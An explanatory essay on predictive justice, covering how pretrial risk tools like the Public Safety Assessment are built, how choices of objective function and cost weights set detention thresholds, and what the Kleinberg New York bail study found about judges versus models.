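# What a predictive justice system should aim at: efficient decisions or justice done

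## What courts predict, and why the aim is in dispute

Predictive justice is the use of statistical models in courts to predict either what a person will do or how a court will decide a case. The two uses share a name and many techniques, and people often discuss them as if they were the same.

Risk assessment tools score how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, and a judge may look at the score when deciding whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. Decision predictors use the facts of a case to estimate how the court will rule. Galli and Sartor's *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice* describes commercial platforms that lawyers use to predict how a claim will fare, and research models that read the facts section of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights and classify whether the court upheld the complaint. "Prediction" is a loose word for what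 these research models do, since the judgments already exist.

Risk assessment tools and decision predictors differ in what counts as a correct answer. A risk assessment tool has to match an event in the defendant's life, such as a missed hearing, while a decision predictor has to match the judge's ruling, even if the judge got the law wrong. Galli and Sartor write that the purpose of decision predictors is to anticipate the decisions judges will actually make rather than to supply the right ones.

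In both cases somebody has picked a quantity for the model to do well on, such as accuracy, cost, the number of people in jail, or crimes prevented. People disagree about how that quantity relates to what courts are for, and most of the evidence on this question comes from one early stage of a criminal case.

### Bail and sentencing

After an arrest, a court has to decide what happens to the defendant until the case ends. Petis (2026), in *Pretrial Information Briefing*, lists the options under American state law. The mildest is a citation or summons, followed by release on recognizance (a promise to return), release with conditions such as check-ins, release on cash bail, and preventive detention. Cash bail is money that the defendant or their family must put up before the defendant leaves jail and can lose if the defendant fails to return. A defendant who doesn't have the money may stay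 in jail.

A judge can decide on bail very quickly and with very little information. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in four Utah counties and describe the process there in *Triage Score*. The judge logged into an online system and chose between release, low cash bail, high cash bail and remand, which means jail with no chance to pay. The file held the charges, a sworn paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up and, in half of the trial's design, a risk score. There was no hearing, and neither the defendant nor a defense lawyer spoke.

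All this happens before anyone has established guilt, so the court cannot punish, as the R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) explains. The presumption of innocence means that a person without a conviction should not lose more liberty than necessary because of an accusation. The court may restrict that liberty only to get the person back to court or, where the facts support it, to deal with a risk to public safety.

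Sentencing follows a guilty plea or a conviction, so the court may punish. A judge setting a prison term can consider what the offense deserves and what would deter others, as well as whether the offender is likely to reoffend. A prediction of future arrest is therefore one of several considerations at sentencing. At bail, the risk that the person will flee or offend is almost the only lawful reason to hold anyone, which helps explain why prediction seems so natural there.

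### How a risk model is made

The running example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk assessment tool that a philanthropic foundation, now part of Arnold Ventures, developed in 2013.

According to the Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the tool's builders assembled records of 1,515,051 past cases in nine datasets from seven states, the federal courts and the District of Columbia. They could use only the 746,525 cases, slightly under half, in which the defendant was released at some point. The rest couldn't show what released people do, since a person who is in jail throughout a case cannot skip a hearing.

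The next step is to choose an outcome variable, the event that the model is trained to predict. It has to be something that a clerk or police officer records. Each past case then gets a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it did not. The inputs are the facts known about the defendant at the time. The researchers kept nine of the 960 candidate inputs in the PSA's datasets. When one of the nine was present, the rates of missed court appearances and new arrests were at least 5 percent higher, and the rate of new violent arrests nearly doubled.

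The next step is to fit the model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, describes this as trying many versions of the model on the old cases and keeping the one with the smallest prediction error. A common method is logistic regression. It gives each input *x* a weight *b* and computes the sum *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ and so on. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) then converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability of the event. The PSA's weights appear to come from this method, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy. Most deployed tools are about this simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working exception, a machine learning system at Pennsylvania's parole board.

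Training minimizes the error in predicting the record. It does not account for how a week in jail affects someone or whether holding that person would be fair.

The last step is to test the tool on cases that were not used to build it. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports such a test on 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts. Four other districts were excluded because their jail records were too poor, some of them handwritten or badly scanned. Among defendants with the lowest score for missing court, 90% appeared, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest score. The share with no new arrest or charge fell from 92% at the bottom of the scale to about 60% at the top. The tool predicted violent crime less well.

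The scores do sort people by risk, and the rate of court appearance fell at every step of the scale. But nearly half of the group rated most likely to miss court appeared, and most of the group rated most likely to be arrested again were not. Results on a standard summary measure are similarly mixed. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the predicted outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

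### From nine inputs to a recommendation

The PSA produces three results. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that supports courts in using the tool, defines them in *How the PSA Works*. Failure to appear means the defendant missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant or something similar. New criminal arrest means any arrest while on release, including one by citation or summons. New violent criminal arrest means any such arrest for a violent offense. The PSA reports the first two as scores from 1 to 6 and the third as a flag that is either present or absent.

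The points behind them are public. This is how the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets them out:

| Input | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
| Current violent offense | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 for any prior conviction | 1 | 1 for any prior conviction |
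| Prior felony conviction | (counted above) | 1 | (counted above) |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Earlier tools combined the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest into one number. The PSA's designers wanted to keep these risks separate, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids users from combining the tool's three results into a single score.

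The scores then go into a decision-making framework, a local table that turns them into a recommendation to the judge. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the table has a row for each of the six failure-to-appear scores and a column for each of the six new-arrest scores. Each cell gives a risk level from 1 to 5. Level 1 means release with no supervision, level 4 means release with intensive supervision, and level 5 means a detention hearing. A violence flag moves the defendant up one level.

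A 35-year-old with a pending charge, one old misdemeanor conviction, two missed hearings in the past two years and another before that has all 7 points for failure to appear, which gives a score of 6. The same person has 6 of 13 points for new arrest, which gives a score of 4. In New Orleans, that pair of scores falls in level 5, a detention hearing. A second defendant, who scores 2 for failure to appear and 5 for new arrest, is more likely to be arrested again but falls in level 4, release under supervision.

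That may be the right priority, since a court cannot try people who don't turn up. But no dataset settled it, so someone in New Orleans had to decide how much weight to give a missed hearing relative to a new arrest, and the table records that decision. The tool itself follows the developer's rule against combining the scores, but each locality then combines them in a document it writes. As Severson and colleagues note, identical scores can therefore lead to different release conditions in different places.

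In 2018 the developer replaced the framework with a "Release Conditions Matrix", which a judge consults only after deciding to release a defendant. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* asks localities that still use the older framework to drop it, and says that no matrix should recommend detention or cash bail. PSA scores alone should not determine whether someone stays in jail. Localities can ignore this advice, and the framework in the Utah trial still produced recommendations on bail.

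The PSA is now common in courts. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 other counties and cities, three of which started in 2026. Petis found in January 2026 that the bail laws of 24 states provide for pretrial risk assessment, whether with the PSA or another tool. The measured effects of the scores on judges' decisions have so far been modest.

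### A defendant with a 30% score

Suppose police arrest a woman for stealing tools from a building site. A risk assessment tool puts her chance of a new arrest before trial at 30%. She has a six-year-old at home and a warehouse job that she will lose if she misses a week of work.

The 30% describes a group. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 released people with records like hers will have a new arrest, but the estimate doesn't show whether she will be one of them. In the New Mexico sample, her 30% would fall between the rate for the average defendant, 20%, and the rate for those with the top score, about 40%. A leaflet from Fresno County prints PSA results as success rates, so hers would appear as 70%. The two figures are equivalent, though they probably feel different to a judge.

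If the only aim were to prevent new arrests before trial, the judge would detain her and also the defendant with a 5% score, because jail would keep both from being arrested again. A judge concerned only with liberty would release everyone. Any rule in between needs a threshold of predicted risk above which defendants are detained, and setting it requires a view about how bad each kind of mistake is.

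The PSA's nine inputs include neither her job nor her child. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells judges to consider employment and family life along with the charge and what the lawyers say. A judge who works from a paper file, as in Utah, has no obvious way of learning about either. A modeler could add them as inputs if they improved the prediction, but then they would count only as evidence about her risk. The judge has another reason to care about them, because jail would make her lose her job and separate her from her child.

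The presumption of innocence fits even less well, because it is a rule about how the state must treat people it has not convicted and carries no information about what a defendant will do next. It protects the defendant with a 60% score as much as the one with a 6% score.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which built the PSA, wrote in 2016 that the pretrial process should protect public safety and assure appearance in court "while honoring individuals' constitutional rights", including the presumption of innocence. The PSA has scores for public safety and appearance but no score for those rights, and it is hard to imagine what one would look like.

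Galli and Sartor describe the same difficulty in engineering. Developers hardly ever build predictive justice systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by collecting rewards for good results. Galli and Sartor's explanation is that the programmer would have to state the objective in advance, and the objectives of justice and their relative importance are controversial. A system rewarded for matching judges will imitate the average judge. If the reward is for reducing crime, somebody must also account for what imprisonment does to offenders and their families.

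The developers reply that the model estimates the risk and the judge considers everything else. That is reasonable, but it depends on the model measuring something a court has good reason to care about, and on judges still giving due weight to what the model doesn't measure once they have seen a risk score.

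## What an objective function contains

A risk score becomes a rule about whom to detain only when somebody adds an objective function, a formula that puts a number on how much better one possible result is than another. Turning scores into decisions takes five choices: the event to predict (the outcome variable), the penalty for predicting it badly (the training loss), the options open to the court, the weight given to each result, and the constraints, which are limits the court must respect whatever those weights are. A tool's developer makes the first two choices, but even accurate scores don't settle the other three.

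Textbooks usually list the options and constraints separately from the objective. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that all three involve value judgments, and that calling a decision "optimal" does not justify it.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these choices. A court has 1,000 defendants. A well-calibrated tool gives 600 of them a 10% risk of a new arrest before trial, 300 a 30% risk and 100 a 60% risk. The woman accused of stealing tools is in the 30% group. For simplicity, assume that each person has at most one new arrest, that every new arrest reflects a real crime, and that detention prevents all new arrests. If the court releases everyone, it should expect 60 + 90 + 60 = 210 rearrests.

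### The outcome variable and the training loss

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* defines "predictive optimization" as choosing a target, learning from data what predicts it, and basing decisions on the predictions. People argue about which facts should count and how much when they make ordinary rules, but in predictive optimization the data determine how much each fact counts once the target is fixed, so most of the argument has to be about the target.

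The outcome a model is trained to predict affects whom it ranks highest. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City. State law required judges there to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main model predicted missed appearances. In simulations, detaining people in the order of that model's scores would also have reduced violent crime. But a model trained on violent crime would have reduced it more, and could have cut murder, rape and robbery by 57.3% without jailing more people.

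For models that produce probabilities, the usual training loss is log loss:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is the recorded outcome, 1 or 0. Fitting the model means minimizing the average penalty over the past cases. One of the two terms is always zero, so the penalty is −log *p* for a person who had a new arrest and −log(1 − *p*) for a person who did not. Confident mistakes get a much larger penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 1.20 if the model gave 30% to someone who then had a new arrest, and 4.61 if it gave that person 1%.

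Log loss rewards stating the true probability. Among the 300 defendants with a 30% risk, the average penalty is 0.61 if the model gives each of them 30%, 0.76 if it gives them 10%, and 0.79 if it gives them 60%. Any single figure other than 30% produces a higher average penalty than 30% does. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule with this property "strictly proper". Such rules began in meteorology as a way to grade forecasters without giving them a reason to report anything other than what they believed.

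Log loss would be a neutral choice for a perfect model, but real models are imperfect. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two strictly proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect models is better, even with unlimited data. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains log loss as a weighted average of the harm from acting on the model's predictions. The average covers every possible view of how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed offender, and the most extreme views get the most weight. A developer who trains with log loss therefore averages over all these views, including some that no judge holds, instead of choosing one. Developers may not have considered this, and Laufer and colleagues note that people sometimes pick a loss because it is easy to compute.

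### Options, costs and constraints

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that research on fair algorithms usually reduces the judge's options at bail to two, release or detain. A court could have many other options, such as paying for transport or childcare on the day of the hearing, sending text reminders, or referring the defendant to drug counseling. If the formula includes only release and detention, jail may be the best available option for a defendant who keeps forgetting court dates, even though a text message would have been enough.

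The system also needs a separate prediction for each option. The woman's 30% is an estimate of what will happen if the court releases her. Mitchell and colleagues point out that prediction-based systems usually estimate the outcome under one decision and assume that the outcome under the other is known. That assumption is roughly right for jail but wrong for cash bail, because a defendant who pays goes home and could still offend. In their work on the Utah trial, Imai and colleagues give separate weights to crime after release and crime after cash bail. The ordinary risk-score approach is the special case in which crime by someone out on cash bail has a weight of zero.

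An objective function assigns costs to results. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) openly assume, for simplicity, that every violent crime is equally bad and that every detention has the same cost whoever the defendant is. The mathematics works without these assumptions, but the researchers keep them because the cost of detaining a particular person is hard to estimate. The woman's child and job count as part of the cost of jailing her.

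A constraint, unlike a harm counted in the objective, cannot be outweighed. If the objective counts separating a parent from a child as a serious harm, enough prevented crime will outweigh it, but a law against jailing a child's only carer before trial applies however much crime the jailing would prevent. Laufer and colleagues call such limits "values-driven constraints", and the most common ones concern fairness between groups. Counting the violation of a right as a harm in the formula therefore allows the right to be outweighed. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, makes a similar point about adding rights violations to the list of bad outcomes and then computing an expected value, which many philosophers think is the wrong way to treat rights.

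Other constraints are practical, such as the number of beds in the jail. When beds are limited, the woman's result depends not only on her own score and the costs, but also on who else the police arrested that week.

Even if the tool improved enough to identify the 210 people who would be arrested again, the court would still have to decide whether preventing a shoplifting charge justifies jailing someone for two months, whether a ride to court would be enough instead, and whether it may jail anyone for something they have not yet done.

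### Two ways to price a detention

The threshold for detention follows from the weights given to crime and detention. Suppose the only options are to release or detain. Give one crime a weight of 1 and each detention a weight of *c*, so that *c* = 0.2 means five detentions are as bad as one crime.

If the court releases a defendant whose risk is *p*, the expected cost is *p* × 1, or simply *p*. If it detains the defendant, there is no crime and the cost is *c* for certain. Detention is therefore the cheaper choice when

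*p* > *c*

Corbett-Davies and colleagues add up the crimes prevented and subtract *c* for each person detained, where *c* is the harm of one detention relative to the value of preventing one crime. The total is highest when the court detains everyone whose risk is at least *c*. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a simple case in which preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm. Then *c* is 0.5, and the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%.

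The other approach puts a price only on mistakes. A false positive, detaining someone who would have caused no harm, costs C_FP. A false negative, releasing someone who then does cause harm, costs C_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. A detained defendant with risk *p* would have caused no harm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of detention is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. The expected cost of release is *p* × C_FN. Detention is cheaper when

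(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same people. Suppose a crime still counts as a loss of 1, and a detention counts as a loss of 0.7. If every detention counts, the threshold for detention is a 70% risk, and none of the 1,000 defendants reaches it. If only mistaken detentions count, the threshold is 0.7/1.7, or about 41%, and the court jails the 100 people with a 60% risk. Of those 100, 40 would not have been rearrested, so the loss from jailing the group is 40 × 0.7 = 28, against 60 prevented rearrests. Counting the other 60 detentions as well raises the loss to 70, which is more than the 60 prevented, so the detentions are no longer worthwhile.

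The two rules differ most for petty offenses. Under the rule that counts only mistakes as harms, the threshold stays below 100% however high C_FP is, so a court following it would jail anyone who was certain to commit the offense, even if the offense was trivial and jail would ruin them. A court following the rule that counts every detention as a harm never uses jail when it thinks jail is worse than the crime (*c* above 1).

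An objective function that penalizes only mistakes rests on the moral claim that jailing someone who would otherwise have offended does no harm that counts. That claim is hard to accept before trial. Such a person loses their job and apartment just as a low-risk defendant detained by mistake does. Long assumes for the sake of argument that pretrial detention can be justified, but adds in a footnote that detaining people who would have had a new arrest may plausibly violate their rights too. To argue that these defendants have no complaint because jail only stopped them from doing wrong is to treat jail as punishment for an act they have not committed.

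One technical objection is that the formula has an equivalent version in terms of false positives and false negatives, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues correctly say. If C_FP is *c* and C_FN is 1 − *c*, the threshold is again *c*. Flores and colleagues use a cost table of exactly this form. But 1 − *c* is the harm of the crime minus the cost of the detention that would have prevented it. A judge or legislator who has to say how bad a false negative is will probably think of the whole harm of the crime and answer 1. The calculation then omits the cost of detaining would-be offenders, even though no one decided to omit it.

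Ordinary language makes it easy to leave some of the harm of detention out of an objective function. In The Marshall Project's *In Defense of Risk-Assessment Tools*, Adam Neufeld argues that officials must set the goals themselves and cannot leave them to an algorithm's creator. He gives the example of comparing the harm of a defendant skipping trial with the harm of holding someone "who was actually not a risk". This comparison omits the harm of jailing a defendant who was a risk. How much harm detention does, and whether that harm should depend on what the person would have done, are difficult questions, but a court answers the second when it chooses to count the harm either for everyone detained or only for those who were not a risk.

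### One set of scores, five results

The table shows what happens to the 1,000 defendants under five objectives. The last column gives the weight per detention, *c*, at which the rule *p* > *c* would lead to the same policy.

| Objective | People detained | Expected rearrests | Detained who would have had no new arrest | Woman with a 30% score | Matching *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize accuracy | 100 | 150 | 40 | Released | 0.5 |
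| Detain the riskiest 20% | 200 | 120 | 110 | Detained with a one-in-three chance | 0.3 |
| Minimize total cost, *c* = 0.2 | 400 | 60 | 250 | Detained | 0.2 |
| Minimize total cost, *c* = 0.7 | 0 | 210 | 0 | Released | 0.7 |
| Minimize crime alone | 1,000 | 0 | 790 | Detained | 0 |

The scores are identical in every row, and the number of people in jail runs from none to all of them.

Accuracy weighs every error the same, which can make it look like the most neutral aim in the table. It counts a decision as correct if the court detains someone who would have had a new arrest or releases someone who would not. The most accurate policy is to detain only the people who are more likely than not to have a new arrest, which gets 810 of the 1,000 cases right. Releasing everyone gets 790 right, so the best detention policy improves accuracy by only two percentage points. Flores and colleagues show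 that maximizing accuracy is the special case in which both kinds of error are treated as equally bad. They remark that in criminal sentencing this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release, contrary to most legal and ethical thinking. They also used a language model to survey papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common way of judging a yes-or-no classifier at two of them, including one devoted to fairness and accountability.

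A quota sets only the number of people to hold, but it still implies a judgment about how the harm of detention compares with the harm of crime. To fill its 200 places, the court takes the 100 defendants at 60% and then has to take 100 of the 300 at 30%. The tool can't distinguish between those 300, because it gives them all the same score. Stopping partway through the 30% group makes sense only if one detention does 0.3 times as much harm as one crime, a figure that nobody chose. That figure would also change with the next group of arrests. If 200 of the defendants had a 60% risk instead of 100, they would fill the jail and the woman would go home, even though her record and score were the same.

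The rows with *c* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.7 at least make the trade-off explicit, so people can argue about it. At 0.2, the court jails 250 people who would have caused no trouble in order to prevent 150 rearrests. Readers will disagree about whether that is acceptable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 20% or a 35% risk should count as high and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crimes, but the tool's accuracy has no bearing on either answer.

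An objective function that only minimizes crime assigns no penalty to detention. Hardly anyone defends this as a policy, but an agency ends up with it if it tracks only crimes by released defendants and literally tries to minimize them.

In a simulation using real New York data, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the same set of predictions could produce either 24.7% fewer missed court appearances with the same share of defendants released, or 41.8% fewer people in jail with the same rate of missed appearances. The choice between these outcomes, or of a point in between, "depends on society's preference".

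Corbett-Davies and Goel list several further complications in real courts that can make a single threshold unsuitable: the harm of detention may vary from person to person, officials may be more averse to risk than a simple average allows for, and one decision may change the value of another. Suppose the harm of jailing the woman is 0.4 because of her child, while the usual figure is 0.2. Her 30% risk is then above the general threshold but below her own, so the court should release her, even though the prediction hasn't changed. A judge who has only the score and the general threshold would jail her.

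### Predictions and decisions

A prediction infers something unknown from evidence and can be accurate, while a decision chooses among possible acts and can be beneficial, harmful or unjust. In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) considers it a "category mistake" to call a decision accurate, and objects to how people who build predictive justice tools often talk as if detaining someone were a way of predicting that the person will offend. Corbett-Davies and Goel, for example, treat the decision to detain as a yes-or-no prediction and count it as a true or false positive.

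Suppose a judge detains a defendant with a 60% risk of a new arrest who would in fact have stayed out of trouble. The tool did not predict that this defendant would offend. It gave a 40% chance of no new arrest, and if it is well calibrated, that prediction was fine, even though the usual label for the case, "false positive", suggests a wrong prediction. If the detention was wrong, it was because the court should not jail people at a 60% risk, or should not have jailed this defendant, and more careful statistics could not have corrected that.

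Predictions and decisions are therefore judged by different norms. A prediction should fit the evidence, be calibrated, and not be systematically wrong about some kinds of people. When it fails, better data or a better model may fix it. A court may detain a particular person only for reasons it can defend, and more data won't supply those reasons. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) makes the same distinction, treating fairness as a property of the prediction and justice as a property of the rule that turns predictions into decisions. On that account, a court can have either one without the other. A perfectly calibrated tool can be used with a rule that jails everyone whose estimated risk is above 10%, and a humane rule can be applied to scores that overstate the risk for one group.

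*From fair predictions to just decisions?* also maintains that the prediction step leaves little room for moral debate. That seems right only once the target is settled. Whether to predict missed hearings or violence is a question about what the court may detain people for, even though a developer usually answers it before any judge sees a score. Beigang therefore judges the choice of target by the norms for decisions, which require the target to be a permissible basis for treating people differently.

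The distinction also applies to decision predictors. A lawyer who uses one needs it only to predict what the judge will decide. If a court adopted the same output as its own ruling, it would be making a decision, and matching what judges usually do would no longer be enough. The losing party could ask whether the ruling was right in law, and the model's 80% or 90% success rate would not show that it was.

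## Efficiency: its several meanings and the strongest case for it

Advocates of predictive tools in court often say the tools would make justice more efficient. "Efficient" could mean that a court decides cases quickly, costs taxpayers little, prevents more crime with the same number of people in jail, or makes the decisions that do the most good overall. These aims can conflict. Hiring more judges speeds up a court but costs money, and releasing every defendant saves money on jail but leads to more crime.

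### Speed and cost

Indian courts had about 58 million pending cases in November 2026, according to Mohanty (2026) in *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*. More than 7,300 district judiciary posts and nearly 300 high court judgeships were vacant. Thyagarajan, in *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*, reports that 81,275 cases in the district and subordinate courts were more than 30 years old. When delays are this long, speed is part of doing justice, because a ruling after 30 years may be of no use to the person who asked for it.

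In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India published draft rules that treat speed as a reason to adopt AI. The *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would require every court to look for AI tools that demonstrably reduce delays, improve access to justice or make administration more efficient, and to give written reasons for refusing a tool. The permitted uses include transcription, translation, scheduling, choosing which cases to hear first and monitoring the backlog. The rules were still a draft on November 24, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) described how Indian courts already use AI. Kerala's High Court, for example, requires courts across the state to record witness testimony with an AI tool.

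The same draft bans risk scoring for any purpose in court, including flight risk, reoffending and bail, and no authority could relax that ban. It also bans using AI to predict the outcome of a dispute. India's judges have therefore proposed to pursue efficiency in the sense of speed while rejecting both kinds of predictive justice. These aims are consistent, because producing transcripts faster does not affect who goes to jail.

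Speed is also harder to measure than it looks. *e-Courts Mission Mode Project speeds up disposal of cases* (IANS, 2026) reports, from a government factsheet, that Indian courts consistently close more cases each year than people file. If so, the backlog should be shrinking, but the law minister put it at 56.4 million cases in July 2026 (Pandey, 2026, *Over 96,000 Cases Pending In Supreme Court*), and the November figure was higher. The two counts may not cover the same courts, and filings may bunch at certain times of year. Still, a court that wants to close many cases has a reason to take the easy ones first and leave the 30-year-old ones pending. *Supreme Court to launch AI-powered digital platform to track case pendency* (Roy) describes a plan to follow cases across courts in real time. This could reveal the pattern if officials look at the age of the cases as well as the total.

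Public spending is easier to count. Kleinberg and colleagues put the cost of jailing someone at about $30,000 a year and the average stay in New York City at about two months, so an average stay costs the city roughly $5,000. The city's budget doesn't include the warehouse wages that the woman accused of stealing tools would lose. A court that aimed only to limit its own spending would jail hardly anyone and keep hearings as short as possible.

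The strongest argument for risk assessment tools is that they can prevent more crime with the same amount of jail. It rests on the broader idea that legal decisions should do the most good overall. Speed and cost give a court little reason to rank defendants by risk.

### Wealth, welfare and fairness

Legal scholars have argued about that broader idea since the 1970s. Richard Posner's *Utilitarianism, Economics, and Legal Theory* (1979) proposed that law should maximize society's wealth. Posner defined wealth as the value of everything people have, measured by what they would pay to get it or, if they already own it, what they would accept to give it up. A legal rule increases wealth if the winners gain more in money than the losers lose, even if nobody compensates the losers. One attraction of this standard is that prices, unlike happiness, can be observed.

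In a bail decision, a rich defendant might pay $50,000 to avoid two months in jail, while a poor one could pay $500 at most, so under this standard jailing the poor defendant would seem to destroy much less wealth. The result changes if defendants already own their liberty and the court considers what they would accept to give it up, because a poor person could then name a very high price. Somebody therefore has to decide who holds the right to liberty before anyone can calculate which decision maximizes wealth.

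Ronald Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, objected that more wealth is not an improvement in itself. He imagined a poor, sick man named Derek who would sell a book, one of his few comforts, for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya, who is rich, would pay $3 for it on the off chance of reading it someday. If an official takes the book and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek, society's wealth rises by a dollar, but Dworkin argued that nothing has improved. If he is right, the extra dollar isn't even a small benefit for a judge to weigh against the injustice to Derek. Posner later stopped claiming that wealth maximization is a moral foundation for law and defended it on more practical grounds.

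Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2002), in *Fairness versus Welfare*, avoid the problem in Dworkin's example by replacing wealth with welfare, which covers everything that matters to a person, including any taste for living under fair rules. Derek's loss of comfort therefore counts in full. The distribution of welfare can count too, so their view does not require simply adding up everyone's welfare. But under their view, principles of fairness, such as giving offenders what they deserve, have no weight of their own.

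Their main argument starts with two bail policies, A and B, that leave every person equally well off. A legislator prefers A because B violates some principle of fairness. Suppose everyone then gets one extra cent under B. If the principle has any real weight, a gain that small will not change the legislator's preference, even though everyone is now better off under B. So anyone who gives fairness independent weight must, in some possible case, choose a policy that is worse for everybody.

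The argument is valid, but it assumes that fairness still carries weight when nobody's interests conflict. Someone could instead believe that fairness is for settling conflicts and should give way whenever a change benefits everyone. Bail decisions nearly always involve a conflict, since the people in jail bear most of the loss and other people get most of the gain. Kaplow and Shavell put much weight on cases in which everyone is equally likely to end up on either side of a rule. People might then all agree to a bail rule before knowing whether they would be defendants or victims. But the chance of arrest depends a great deal on where someone lives and how old they are, so the people agreeing would not face the same odds.

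Kaplow and Shavell's position also does not give a bail court a number for how bad a week in jail is compared with a missed hearing. The best evidence for risk assessment tools is interesting partly because it does not depend on having that number.

### The New York study and its missing outcomes

Kleinberg and colleagues started with 1,460,462 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013. They removed cases in which no judge had to decide on release, such as those in which police had issued a ticket with a court date. That left 758,027 defendants. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed court.

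The model consists of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Its inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record, past missed hearings and age. The model predicted an average risk of 62.6% for the 1% of defendants it ranked as riskiest. But judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released then missed court.

In the New York results, the researchers use "crime" as shorthand for a missed court appearance, so the headline result of about 25% less crime means about 25% fewer missed appearances.

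Calculating such a result is difficult because the records contain outcomes only for people a judge released. If a policy would jail someone the judge released, researchers know what that person did and therefore what jail would have prevented. If it would release someone the judge jailed, they have to guess what that person would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "selective labels problem".

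A jailed defendant might not have behaved like released defendants with a similar record, because the judge may have seen something the record leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo. Suppose tattoos strongly predict trouble and judges never release a young defendant who has one. Then none of the released young defendants have tattoos, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones.

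### Strict and lenient judges

The study's most convincing evidence comes from comparing judges, which avoids this guess. In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges at the same courthouse see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by how often they release defendants. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group's release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower.

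If judges rank defendants well, a stricter judge should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release. The stricter group of judges could have found all its extra detainees among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from there. The rest came from across the risk scale, including people with low scores.

Lenient judges released many people similar to these extra detainees, so the outcomes of releasing such people are known. The second group of judges jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants, which reduced missed appearances by 9.9%. If they had followed the model's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 2.8%, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing the full 6.6%. On average across the four stricter groups, following the ranking would have produced the same benefit with less than half the additional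 jailing.

The lenient judges don't seem to have been unusually good at spotting dangerous people, which would have been an alternative explanation because it would make everyone they released look safe. When the researchers trained a model only on people whom the lenient judges had released, its predictions for people released by stricter judges were about right on average.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which defendants judges would jail, without giving it any information about what the defendants did afterwards. Jailing people in the order this model ranked them would have achieved the second group's 9.9% reduction with 4.7% more defendants in jail instead of 6.6%, so the model did better than the judges it imitated. The researchers conclude that whatever judges notice outside the record, perhaps a defendant's manner or clothes, tends to make their predictions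 worse. Models trained on a single judge's cases also outperformed the real judges, so the improvement does not come only from averaging many opinions.

### The simulated gains

The comparison of judges covers only additional detentions. If courts ranked everyone by the model's score, they would also release some people whom judges had jailed. To estimate the effect, the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes for those people using similar defendants who had been released. The two figures already given, about 25% fewer missed appearances or about 42% fewer people in jail, come from this estimate.

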